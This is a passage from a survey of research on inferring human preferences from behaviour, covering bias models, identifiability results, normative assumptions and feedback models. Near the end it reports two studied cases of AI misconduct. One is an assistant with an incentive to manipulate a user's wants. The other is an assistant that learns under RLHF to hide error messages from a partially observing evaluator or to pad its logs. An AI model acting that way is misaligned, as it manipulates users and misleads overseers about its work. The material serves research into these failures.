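The third experiment used the three lunches. Of 50 people, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café, close to the program's 0.59. The published margin of error is 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split, but it is still evidence against the idea that people assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

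Agreement with human judges is an unusual test, because the walkers were drawings and had no real preferences for the program to infer correctly. The experiments show that the program attributes preferences roughly as people do. That is useful if people do this well, but it means that both the model and the test depend on human judgement about what counts as an error. Evans and colleagues list finding a different standard among their priorities for further work.

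Evans and colleagues took hyperbolic discounting from the psychologist George Ainslie and from economists such as David Laibson, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. The evidence for it includes reversals like the one with the 100 dollars. A reversal shows that someone's choices are inconsistent over time, but not which choice was the mistake. Evans and colleagues settle that by treating the undiscounted utilities as the real preferences, which favours Nadia's preference when she set out for the café over her preference at the doughnut shop's door. The same judgement is easier to accept in their opening example, a daily smoker who wishes to quit and regrets smoking. Smoking seems like an error there because of the wish and the regret, neither of which is part of the discount curve.

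Later models add other limits from psychology. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) concerns biases in what people attend to. In their study of road-crossing and driving, Kim and colleagues let foresight vary, citing laboratory findings such as people's tendency to stop thinking through a plan that starts with a large loss. Their measures of foresight correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsivity, which suggests that the measures reflect something about the participants beyond the fit to their moves. The correlation does not show whether a short-sighted move was a mistake.

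### How an error can reveal a preference

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan organised many biases around the update that value iteration repeats:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

Here P gives the odds of each next state. Changing one part of this formula gives a person with one kind of error.

| Part changed | Error | What the person does |
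|---|---|---|
| Taking the maximum | Boltzmann noise | Sometimes picks worse actions |
| The odds | Illusion of control | Treats the likeliest outcome as nearly certain |
| The odds | Optimism or pessimism | Exaggerates the odds of good or bad outcomes |
| The rewards | Loss aversion | Gives losses more weight than gains |
| Adding rewards up | Neglect of duration | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
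| The discounting | Short-sightedness | Discounts too steeply, or looks only a few steps ahead |
| The discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Is especially impatient about the near future |

Each error has an adjustable strength. Chan and colleagues simulated the people because nobody can assign a real person a single bias or look up their true rewards. An experimenter would already need to know the participants' biases to work out their rewards.

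The main test used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 candidate reward functions. The observer knew which error the person made and how strong it was, watched up to 30 steps, and calculated the probability of each candidate. For every error except loss aversion, at least one strength made the true reward easier to identify than if the person had been rational. Moderately strong optimism helped most.

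For example, in a small gridworld, a rational person always walks round a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer square is worth 1 or nothing. Someone who looks only five steps ahead goes to the nearer square if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth nothing. An observer can therefore tell whether the nearer square has a reward from this person's route, but not from the rational person's. In general, behaviour is informative when it varies with the reward, and perfectly rational behaviour can be the same for many rewards.

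Chan and colleagues measure this by *mutual information*, or how much seeing a person's policy reduces uncertainty about their reward. They prove that this quantity can be zero for a rational person and as large as possible for a Boltzmann-rational one. The Boltzmann-rational person's mistakes reveal how much better one option is than another, as they did in noisy comparisons.

They found the same effect in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge into a lane between two other cars and the driver could care about speed at one of four levels. Drivers who planned seven moves ahead behaved in much the same way at every level, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned three moves ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Watching them reduced the observer's uncertainty about as much as ruling out two of the four levels.

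Chan and colleagues' result shows what some errors can reveal, but they compared each error at its most informative strength. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference harder. The observer also had an exact model of the error, which nobody has for a real person.

### The price of naming the wrong bias

When the observer instead assumed Boltzmann noise for everyone, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. The tests measured *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true reward. With 64 equally likely candidates, an observer that ignores the behaviour gives the true reward a probability of 1/64, for a log loss of about 4.2. An observer with the wrong model may grow confident in a false reward and give the true one a much lower probability. If that probability were one in a thousand, the log loss would be 6.9.

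An approximately right model often did much better. In many cases it only needed the right kind of error, even if the strength was wrong. Even confusing the two forms of short-sightedness, steep discounting and planning only a limited number of steps ahead, was better than assuming noise. These results are more encouraging than those of Shah and colleagues, where using a neural network planner often hurt performance more than learning the bias helped. Chan and colleagues avoided that loss by planning exactly in the small environments.

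Their list of biases comes from behavioural economics and cognitive science, but in the simulations the programmers decide what people really want. They chose a reward function and a discount rate, and they call a person irrational if that person's planner falls short of the best policy for at least one reward. A person who discounts more steeply than the environment's rate is therefore making an error by definition.

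Chan and colleagues model loss aversion by replacing each reward r with f(r), and they point out that the resulting person acts exactly like a rational person whose rewards are f(r). In one version, f(r) is log(1 + r) for gains and −2 log(1 + |r|) for losses. This person would decline a coin toss that wins 5 or loses 3, because although the average gain is 1, the transformed values are about 1.8 and −2.8. An assistant that regards loss aversion as a bias should accept the bet for them, while one that thinks they mind losses that much should decline it. The formula predicts the person's refusal in both cases, so the assistant's decision depends on whether loss aversion has been labeled a bias.

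### What stays hidden when the bias is known

An observer who knows which bias a person has and exactly how strong it is may still be unable to correct for it, even with unlimited data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove this for hyperbolic discounting and other departures from a constant discount rate. They begin with someone deciding whether to join a gym. The rewards are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits afterwards and 0 for going home. The person discounts hyperbolically with a k of 1.

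Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways to handle the conflict:

- A *resolute* person joins and exercises, keeping to the original plan.
- A naive person joins and then goes home.
- A sophisticated person expects to go home and doesn't join.

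With a constant discount rate all three would do the same thing.

They then give each type Boltzmann noise and ask how much of the reward can be inferred from its policy. For naive and sophisticated people, the policy determines the reward up to a new form of potential shaping. Like ordinary potential shaping, it shifts the values of all the actions in a state equally, but these are the values that a naive or sophisticated person would calculate. No simple formula gives the altered rewards, which have to be worked out backwards from the final step, so the proofs cover only environments where every sequence of events ends within a fixed number of steps. Skalse and Abate do not determine the exact ambiguity for resolute people.

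The gym example shows how large this ambiguity can be. Nadia is naive, and her rewards may be the ones above. Or she may get 1 from joining, 4 from exercising, which she enjoys, and −10 afterwards, because it hurts her back. At the gym, exercising is then worth 4 − 10/2 = −1, as before. At the start, her best plan is to join and go straight home, which is worth 1, as before. She acts identically under both sets of rewards and makes mistakes equally often.

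An assistant that wants to correct her impatience might plan with a constant discount rate of 0.9. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 27 = 11 under the first rewards and 4 − 9 = −5 under the second. The assistant should urge her to exercise if she has the first rewards and to go home if she has the second, but it can't tell from her behavior which she has. Holding her to the plan she made before joining doesn't help either, because under the second rewards she never planned to exercise.

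Skalse and Abate prove that nearly every environment of this kind has the same problem. For any true reward, another reward fits the behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies at the assistant's constant rate, unless that rate gives the next step the same weight as the person does. In the example, the person gives the next step a weight of 0.5, and at a rate of 0.5 exercising is worth −1 under both sets of rewards. Even when the weights for the next step match, some environments have this problem if later weights differ.

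This is a serious obstacle, because correcting a discounting bias means planning with a different discount function. A little outside knowledge would help a great deal. For example, an observer who knew that she feels better after exercising could reject the second set of rewards. Evans and colleagues get some of this help from their map, because they attach utilities to the restaurants and must use the same few numbers to explain choices made at different distances.

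Skalse and Abate take hyperbolic discounting from experiments on people and other animals, and do not say which of the three types fits people best. They acknowledge that when preferences change over time, there is no longer a single sense in which one policy is better than another. The experiments may establish the shape of the discount curve, but someone still has to decide whether an assistant should follow the preferences Nadia had when she joined the gym or her current wish to go home.

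### Separating beliefs from wants

A false belief looks easier to classify as an error, since it can be compared with the facts. The difficulty is finding out what someone believes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the problem in a survey that joins the economists' work with IRL. A rational person's policy depends on a discount rate γ, a reward function R and beliefs b about what each action leads to:

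$$\pi = f(\gamma, R, b).$$

The policy alone can't determine the rewards, the beliefs and the discount rate. In the earlier example with 10 states and 5 actions, the policy has only 40 numbers, too few to determine even the 50 rewards. The beliefs add 450 unknown probabilities, and the discount rate adds one more unknown.

Nadia's evenings show the trade-off. Assume that she is Boltzmann-rational with a noise parameter of 1 and watches another episode five nights in six, so that watching must seem better to her than going to bed by about 1.6. Changing any one of three numbers in the original example can explain her behaviour exactly:

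| What the observer leaves open | What her behaviour then implies |
|---|---|
| The reward for watching | It is 5.2, not 2 |
| Her belief about waking rested | She thinks the chance is 0.91, not 0.2 |
| Her discount rate | It is 0.1, not 0.9 |

Economists usually fix the beliefs by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the true odds, and economists can estimate those odds from data. They often fix the discount rate too, and then recover the rewards using an anchor action. In Nadia's case, these assumptions rule out the possibility that she fools herself every night, so economists would attribute her evenings to a great love of the series.

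Some newer IRL methods learn directly from records of what followed each action, without estimating the odds. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still implicitly assume rational expectations, because they take what happened as a guide to what the person expected.

### Tennis players who want to win

If the observer can fix the rewards instead, they can try to infer the beliefs. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied whether professional players serve to the receiver's left, right or body. They assumed that the server wants to win. If a server mixes the three directions as game theory recommends, each must give the same chance of winning the service game, because otherwise the server should use the best one more often. They rejected this equality for most of the elite players they analysed.

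They then calculated the best serve for every score, given the directions of the two previous first serves. Serving this way would have raised Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent, and Djokovic's against Nadal from 83 to 93.7 per cent. These gains assume that the receiver doesn't adapt, but a receiver eventually would.

To find out why the players fell short, Anderson and colleagues looked for beliefs about each serve's chances that would make the actual serves sensible. They compared models in which the server plans for the whole service game, the current point, or only the next serve. The current-point model usually fitted best. The players' choices were nearly optimal given the beliefs this model implied, so the researchers attribute most of the shortfall to wrong beliefs and little to an inability to optimise.

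The beliefs inferred from behavior depend on which planner the model assumes. Anderson and colleagues nearly always rejected the model that plans for the whole game, because it would require servers to be far more pessimistic than their real results justify. Their reasoning is sensible, but it assumes that experienced professionals can't be that wrong about their own serves.

The study depends less on judging what people really want than the work on discounting does, because everyone involved agrees on what counts as winning. Real serves also show whether the inferred beliefs are false. Nadal's serves alone can't rule out that he serves to a particular side because he enjoys it, but we reject that explanation because of what we know about professional tennis. Nadia's evenings have no score, so to infer her beliefs the same way, an observer would first have to know how much she values the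 episode and the next morning.

### Testing for a bias by changing what happens

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer who sees only actions can detect a distorted view of the world at all. Their user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities, and learns from each result. One kind of user has a fixed distortion, which registers a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability μ then seems to succeed with probability

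$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

If Nadia overlooks half of her good meals and never mistakes a bad one for good, u is 0.5 and v is 0. Two cafés that serve her good meals 60 and 40 per cent of the time then seem to do so 30 and 20 per cent of the time. She behaves exactly like someone who starts with the same beliefs, judges meals accurately and visits cafés that really are that bad, so no record of visits, however long, can distinguish the two. This distortion preserves the order of the cafés, but with u at 0 and v at 1 it would reverse the order, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's minimiser reverses a preference.

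*Confirmation bias* is different because it depends on what the user already believes. In the paper's model, the more confident users are in an option, the more likely they are to register its failures as successes. Such a user can stay with a worse option forever. Biechy and colleagues prove that an experiment can reveal this bias, but it is still unknown whether passive observation can. In the experiment, the observer makes the favoured option fail many times in a row and then watches the next choice. An unbiased user abandons the option, while a biased user who was confident enough beforehand returns to it. A long enough run of failures makes the chance of misclassifying the user as small as the observer likes.

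The same experiment can't distinguish the Nadia who overlooks good meals from an accurate person, since both register a forced failure as a failure. It also works only if both users care only about success. Someone who goes back to a café after ten bad meals may be filtering out the evidence, or may go there to see a friend. Unlike the success of a serve, the success of a meal may not be separate from how the person experiences it. If Nadia enjoys a dish because she expected to, the model treats her enjoyment as a misperceived failure, which is already a judgement about what she wants from lunch.

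## Evidence beyond observed choices

People make judgements like this about each other all the time, and they often agree. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call for a minimal set of such assumptions that a machine could use.

Armstrong had already defined the term in a blog post, *Normative assumptions* (2017), as anything that favours one of two compatible pairs over the other. Such an assumption can give the two pairs different starting probabilities, or add a rule for updating those probabilities after certain observations. Armstrong treats the assumption as part of the definition of a person's reward, not as a way of finding a reward that exists independently. Someone who thinks there is a fact about whether Nadia likes cake could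 accept the same assumption as a fallible guide to that fact.

### Regret

Armstrong's first candidate was regret, in the everyday sense of being sorry about how something turned out. Suppose Nadia receives either a sword or an iPhone, chosen by a coin toss. If she gets the sword she says she is happy with it, and if she gets the phone she says she is unhappy. Let *a* be how much more she values the sword than the phone. Let *b* be the reward she gets from saying she is happy instead of unhappy, whatever she has received, and let *c* and *d* be what having the sword or the phone adds to *b*. If she plans rationally, her words imply only that

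$$b + c \ge 0 \ge b + d.$$

If she always does what she wants least, both inequalities reverse. Neither pair of inequalities contains *a*, because without an assumption about what her words mean, they are only sounds she may enjoy making. If we assume that expressions of regret show what people want, then *a* cannot be negative, so she wants the sword at least as much as the phone.

This doesn't show that she plans well, because she might want the sword, want to lie about it, and bungle the lie. But suppose she also acts to improve her chance of getting the sword. An observer who still thinks she bungled a lie must now assume a planner that is sensible about getting presents and perverse about discussing them. That planner is more complicated, so a preference for simplicity now favors the explanation that she plans well.

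Expressed regret is limited as evidence because people don't always mean what they say about their feelings. They may say they love a present because their grandmother is in the room. Armstrong admits that how far to trust expressed regret depends on context in complicated ways, and a long list of exceptions would cancel the advantage of simplicity. He suggests asking people when expressions of regret are likely to be sincere, or looking for signs of real regret in the brain and body. Even sincere regrets may conflict. If Nadia is sorry every morning that she stayed up, but also sorry on the nights when she misses the episode, somebody still has to decide which regret counts.

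### Why did Alice call?

In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong set aside the brain's wiring, noting that it might be more informative if combined with further assumptions. He later returned to it with a poker example that Xavier O'Rourke had developed.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice must either call Bob's bet or fold. She has three kings and two tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and think that a big win would flatter him. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, since the first requires Alice to win and the second requires Bob to win.

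| What Alice wants | She goes by the cards and expects to win | She goes by Bob's confidence and expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Calls | Folds |
| Bob | Folds | Calls |

Alice calls, which rules out two of the four combinations but leaves both goals possible. In *Poker example: (not) deducing someone's preferences* (2018), Armstrong argued that a longer record of her choices might not help. Someone who mainly wants money may accept Bob as a consolation prize, and someone who wants Bob may play hard early on so that Bob enjoys his final victory more. Asking her may not help either, since people have strong reasons to lie about poker and attraction.

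That overstates how hard it would be to find out Alice's preference. Armstrong later agreed in *Figuring out what Alice wants* (2018) that we could probably tell from how she responds to Bob's flirting, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does if she glimpses his cards. But he argued that we can do this only because we already know a lot about people. An agent could want Bob and still act in every situation as if it wanted money, though it wouldn't be human as we understand humans.

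Armstrong and Mindermann then describe two programs that Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but the first suggests that Alice wants money and the second suggests that she wants Bob. The theorem doesn't rule out telling the programs apart by how they work, because it covers only what an observer can learn from the policy.

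But this interpretation relies on the variable names. The second program only calculates a number from Bob's behaviour and calls if the number is below one half. If the number is Alice's chance of winning, she is trying to lose, but if it is her chance of losing, she is trying to win and thinks Bob's confidence is a bluff. The calculation is the same in both cases, and brains have no variable names to distinguish them. Philosophers and AI researchers call working out what such internal symbols stand for the *symbol grounding* problem.

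Armstrong thinks we could infer what the number means from its other connections. In *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*, he proposes checking whether it changes in the right direction after Bob reveals his cards and depends sensibly on Alice's own hand. In a harder case, Alice plays a word-guessing game, and her model of her teammate gets worse every round. She may be trying and failing to understand him, or she may be losing on purpose. Armstrong would call it failure if the faulty part belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she thinks about her teammate.

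This is good evidence about Alice's beliefs, because we can compare them with the cards. Her goal is harder to infer. Even if we knew that the number was her chance of winning, the program would call when the number is below one half either because she wants to lose or because she wants to win and something goes wrong between her belief and her action. We would normally dismiss the second explanation, but in doing so we assume that she acts sensibly on her beliefs.

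### Labelling the parts of a mind

*Learning human preferences* generalises the example by distinguishing three levels of access to an agent. With *black-box* access, an observer can find out what the agent would do in any situation. With *white-box* access, the observer can also see its algorithm. *Structured white-box* access adds labels showing which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, preferences, and so on. Armstrong thinks people have a mixture of black-box and structured white-box access to each other, because they observe behaviour and interpret it with a theory of mind.

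Many algorithms can produce the same behaviour, and choosing the simplest often works well. Armstrong claims that choosing the simplest option fails when we go on to label the algorithm's parts. Suppose we require only that the beliefs and preferences take in observations and pass something on to a part that selects actions. The two labels could then be swapped. Worse, both parts could shrink to wires that pass information along, while the action selector contains the rest of the brain. This is the indifferent planner again, and it is simpler than a sensible labelling, which has to specify where each part begins and ends.

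The remedy is to say more about what a preference is. For example, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, and an observer might also be told that a red face and shouting mean anger. Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which an algorithm can work out the rest from a few such assumptions. In his pessimistic scenario, beliefs, biases and preferences are so entangled that even many examples won't separate them.

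One commenter asked what would follow if preferences were only a summary that onlookers compute from many parts of the algorithm, with no part corresponding to them. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent. Another commenter pointed out that a hockey match is much easier to describe if you separate a team's goal from its style of play, because the teams swap ends after the first period. This is a good reason to think that a sensible labelling could also be simple, much as Kokotajlo had suggested for planners and rewards. Armstrong replied that it might not be simple for a system without a human theory of mind, but that the question was worth testing. He supports his own claim with diagrams and the earlier theorems, but the theorems are about policies, so they don't prove it.

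### A plan for assembling preferences

In 2019 Armstrong combined these ideas in a research agenda for constructing a single utility function from one person's preferences at a particular time. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the method starts with *partial preferences*, which are simple comparisons within the mental model the person was using when they made them. It then sorts these into levels and combines them from the top down.

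If Nadia thinks "I would rather be rested than tired tomorrow" while imagining two mornings that differ only in that respect, her judgement is a partial preference. The normative assumption is that her preferences consist of judgements like this one, made within her mental models. Someone would collect enough of them by asking her short hypothetical questions that disturb her as little as possible.

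The levels matter when the judgements conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nadia's wish for another episode has a weight of 3 and her wish for a rested morning has a weight of 2. She also wishes she were someone who went to bed on time, which is a preference about her preferences. If that wish halves the weight of the episode, going to bed outweighs it by 2 to 1.5. If it reduces the weight by only a quarter, the episode outweighs going to bed by 2.25 to 2. Armstrong would let people's own views about how to combine preferences influence such choices, but the designer still has to choose a rule for combining those views.

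Only the small examples in this work are exact. Armstrong presented the agenda as a draft that still needed mathematical rigour, code and experiments, and he gave this route a chance of 10 per cent or a little more. In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he said he did not yet have a full definition of the judgements he was looking for.

A critic in that discussion made the more basic objection that the assumptions Armstrong wanted to extract, which people use when they judge each other, are as hard to identify as the preferences themselves. Armstrong conceded this but still thought the assumptions worth extracting, because the same ones would apply to everyone, whereas learning one person's values doesn't reveal anyone else's. He also argued that looking inside the brain makes both problems solvable.

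The critic replied that looking inside the brain also requires assumptions. If Alice imagines what Bob wants, her brain contains a model of Bob's likes and dislikes, so the observer needs a way to tell them apart from her own. The critic doubted that neuroscience could do this within ten years, but was more optimistic about this approach than about any other way of learning values. The objection seems right, because more data about a brain helps only if the observer has some rule for interpreting it.

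### Using what people already know

Ordinary experiments rely on a surprising amount of knowledge about people, as Armstrong (2021) shows in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*. In a version of the example with invented numbers, Nadia is bidding for chocolate in an auction where her best strategy is to bid exactly what the chocolate is worth to her. She bids 8 for milk chocolate, which the auctioneer calls sweet, and 6 for dark, which the auctioneer calls sour. She bids 1 more if the auctioneer has just mentioned a high number and 1 less after a low one.

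The shift of 1 may be anchoring, or Nadia may enjoy naming numbers close to the last one she heard. Her higher bid for milk chocolate has three possible explanations. She may prefer milk. She may instead value dark at 8 and milk at 6, but be biased by the descriptions, with the word "sweet" adding 2 to her bid and "sour" taking 2 away. Or the words may change her bids by the same amounts because they really change how much she enjoys the chocolate. Combining the two explanations for the shift with these three gives six explanations for the same bids.

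An experimenter could let Nadia choose the number that the auctioneer mentions. If she enjoys matching it, she should choose a low number and save money. If she knows about her anchoring and wants to avoid it, she should choose the amount she would have bid anyway. This test separates the two explanations only if we assume that she likes money and is fairly good at keeping it. Without that assumption, someone could explain the second choice by saying that she also enjoys announcing her true valuation whenever she can. Armstrong accepts that what we assume about people here is true, but argues that a machine won't learn it from watching the bids.

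Armstrong suggested an easy way to provide it in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* (2021). If an AI system already understood human concepts, it might be enough to point it to a collection of psychology research and tell it to treat the findings as roughly true. A commenter asked whether this would lead Armstrong himself to the right assumptions. He said it wouldn't, but he expected it to come much closer than other approaches.

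Large language models make the suggestion more practical, because their training text contains a lot of psychology and many examples of people judging each other. But Armstrong's post is a proposal, not an experiment. If a model predicted that most people would call Nadia's nightly promise to herself self-deception, that would show it had learned a shared human judgement. On Armstrong's view this would be real progress, since such judgements help define what she wants. It wouldn't show that the judgement was correct, and where people disagree about what is rational, the training text contains that disagreement too.

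### Just ask people

The obvious alternative is to ask Nadia what she wants. Her answer is also behaviour, so an observer needs a model of how her answers relate to her wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer one model for many kinds of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options C, which may be explicit or implied. A *grounding function* ψ links each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. The person chooses option c with probability

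$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)},$$

where ξ is a trajectory, r is its total reward and β is the noise parameter of the Boltzmann model.

When someone compares two trajectories, the options are the trajectories themselves. When someone tells a robot "Do not go over the water", the options are all the things they could have said, and the instruction stands for a random choice among the routes that avoid water. When someone switches a robot off, the options are switching it off and doing nothing. Switching it off stands for everything the robot has done so far followed by standing still, so the robot can infer that the person prefers this to whatever it was about to do.

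Suppose an assistant asks Nadia at noon whether it should turn the television off at eleven. It assigns equal probability to two reward functions. Under the first, going to bed is better than watching by 1.6, and under the second it is worse by 1.6. If β is 1, she says yes 83 per cent of the time under the first and 17 per cent under the second, so a yes makes the first about five times as likely as the second. But if she agrees to whatever the assistant suggests, she says yes under both, and her answer gives no evidence about which one is hers.

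Jeon and colleagues derive their formula for people whose choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average, so it already assumes that people answer fairly well. They also warn that the observer may be wrong about an implied set of options. Asking people therefore still requires a normative assumption, but it may allow a better one. For example, trusting what Nadia says at noon is easier to defend than trusting what she does at eleven, when the next episode is about to start.

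What people say and what they do can also conflict. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of someone who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may eat cake in moments of weakness. A model that infers her preferences from what she says and one that infers them from what she does can't both be right. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were can give nonsense, because every candidate reward fits one of the sources very badly.

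When two sources conflict, Krasheninnikov and colleagues spread the probability over a wider range of rewards, including compromises between the two, instead of deciding which source is right. In one example, a customer asks for the shortest flight but has usually bought the cheapest. The four flights cost 1, 2, 6 and 9 dollars and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours, respectively. Her request suggests she wants the last flight, while her past purchases suggest the first, but the second is best if she weighs a dollar and an hour equally. Their assistant should therefore keep all four possibilities open and check with her before booking. This is sensible when asking again is easy, but it doesn't help if what she says and what she does are wrong in the same way.

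Researchers can also try to change how people express their preferences instead of changing the model. Companies train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare outputs and the system learns a reward function from their comparisons. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers can lead people to express preferences in a way that better fits the assumed model. If so, the model would describe people's answers more accurately. But teaching people which standard to apply puts a normative assumption into the instructions.

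Influence is more dangerous when the system that learns from a person can also change what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that such a system may have a reason to change it. Suppose an assistant can leave Nadia alone, which is worth 10 by her real preferences, or manipulate her into wanting something very easy to provide. The assistant is 99 per cent sure that the new want isn't what she really cares about, in which case manipulating her is worth 9. It sees a 1 per cent chance that the new want is real, in which case manipulating her is worth 1,000. The expected value of manipulation is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 18.9, so the assistant will manipulate her even though it is almost certain that leaving her alone would be better.

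### When the person judging can't see everything

People can also give misleading feedback simply because they didn't see what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study evaluators who see only part of an AI system's behaviour. Suppose Nadia asks an assistant to install some software and then reads the log. The assistant can hide error messages, so a log with no errors may mean that the assistant skipped a step, or that the step failed and the assistant hid the error.

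In the model, Nadia forms a belief about what happened and compares logs, with the usual Boltzmann noise in her comparisons. She values each log at the average value of everything that might have produced it, weighted by how likely she thinks each possibility is.

Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's ratings as if she had seen everything. If she isn't suspicious enough of a quiet log, the assistant learns to hide its errors, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. If she is too suspicious, it learns to prove that it did the work by producing long logs that she would rather not read, which they call *overjustification*. They prove a result for the case where each state always produces the same observation. If a policy is best by her ratings but not in fact, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that isn't also best by her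 ratings.

They then suppose that the learning system knows exactly what Nadia believes after reading each log. With full observation, noisy comparisons of complete trajectories determine their values up to an added constant. With partial observation, another value function fits all her ratings if it differs from the true one by a constant plus some function G′ that meets two conditions:

- G′ is a sum of rewards for individual states, as any value function here must be.
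- G′ averages to zero under her beliefs, whichever log she reads.

If only zero meets both conditions, knowing her beliefs provides everything that full observation would have. Otherwise, the remaining ambiguity can change which policy is best, which potential shaping cannot do.

In their first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. Suppose Nadia thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it wasn't hiding them. If a success is worth 5 to her when the assistant wasn't hiding errors and 0 when it was, she values the log at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4. She would also value it at 4 if those two values were 2.5 and 10, since 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4. Under the second set of values, the assistant should hide errors every time, and even perfect knowledge of her beliefs doesn't rule that set out.

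Another log could rule it out if that log left her with different odds between the same two outcomes. At even odds, she would value that log at 2.5 under the first set of values and 6.25 under the second. In the example with long logs, the ambiguity disappears because the value of every sequence must be a sum of rewards for its states, and the same rewards appear in several sequences.

Lang and colleagues prove that, where there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a limited error in the inferred values. An error of one percentage point in the beliefs can still have a small or a large effect. If the system takes the even odds to be 49 to 51, it infers that a success with hidden errors is worth about 0.13, when the true value is 0. But if the second log had left her with odds of 79 to 21, barely different from those after the first log, and the system took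 them to be 78 to 22, it would infer a value of 2.

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on simulated evaluators in four versions of the two examples. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a method given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three of the four. In one of those three, the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain, and they attributed the success to luck. They also constructed a case in which a value function that fits all the feedback leads to a worse policy than standard RLHF does.

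Real evaluators' beliefs are much harder to specify, because they differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a complicated computer system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the few features they care about, or giving evaluators full observation some of the time. They also suggest letting evaluators question the AI system about what it did, which would require a reliable way to find out what the system believes.
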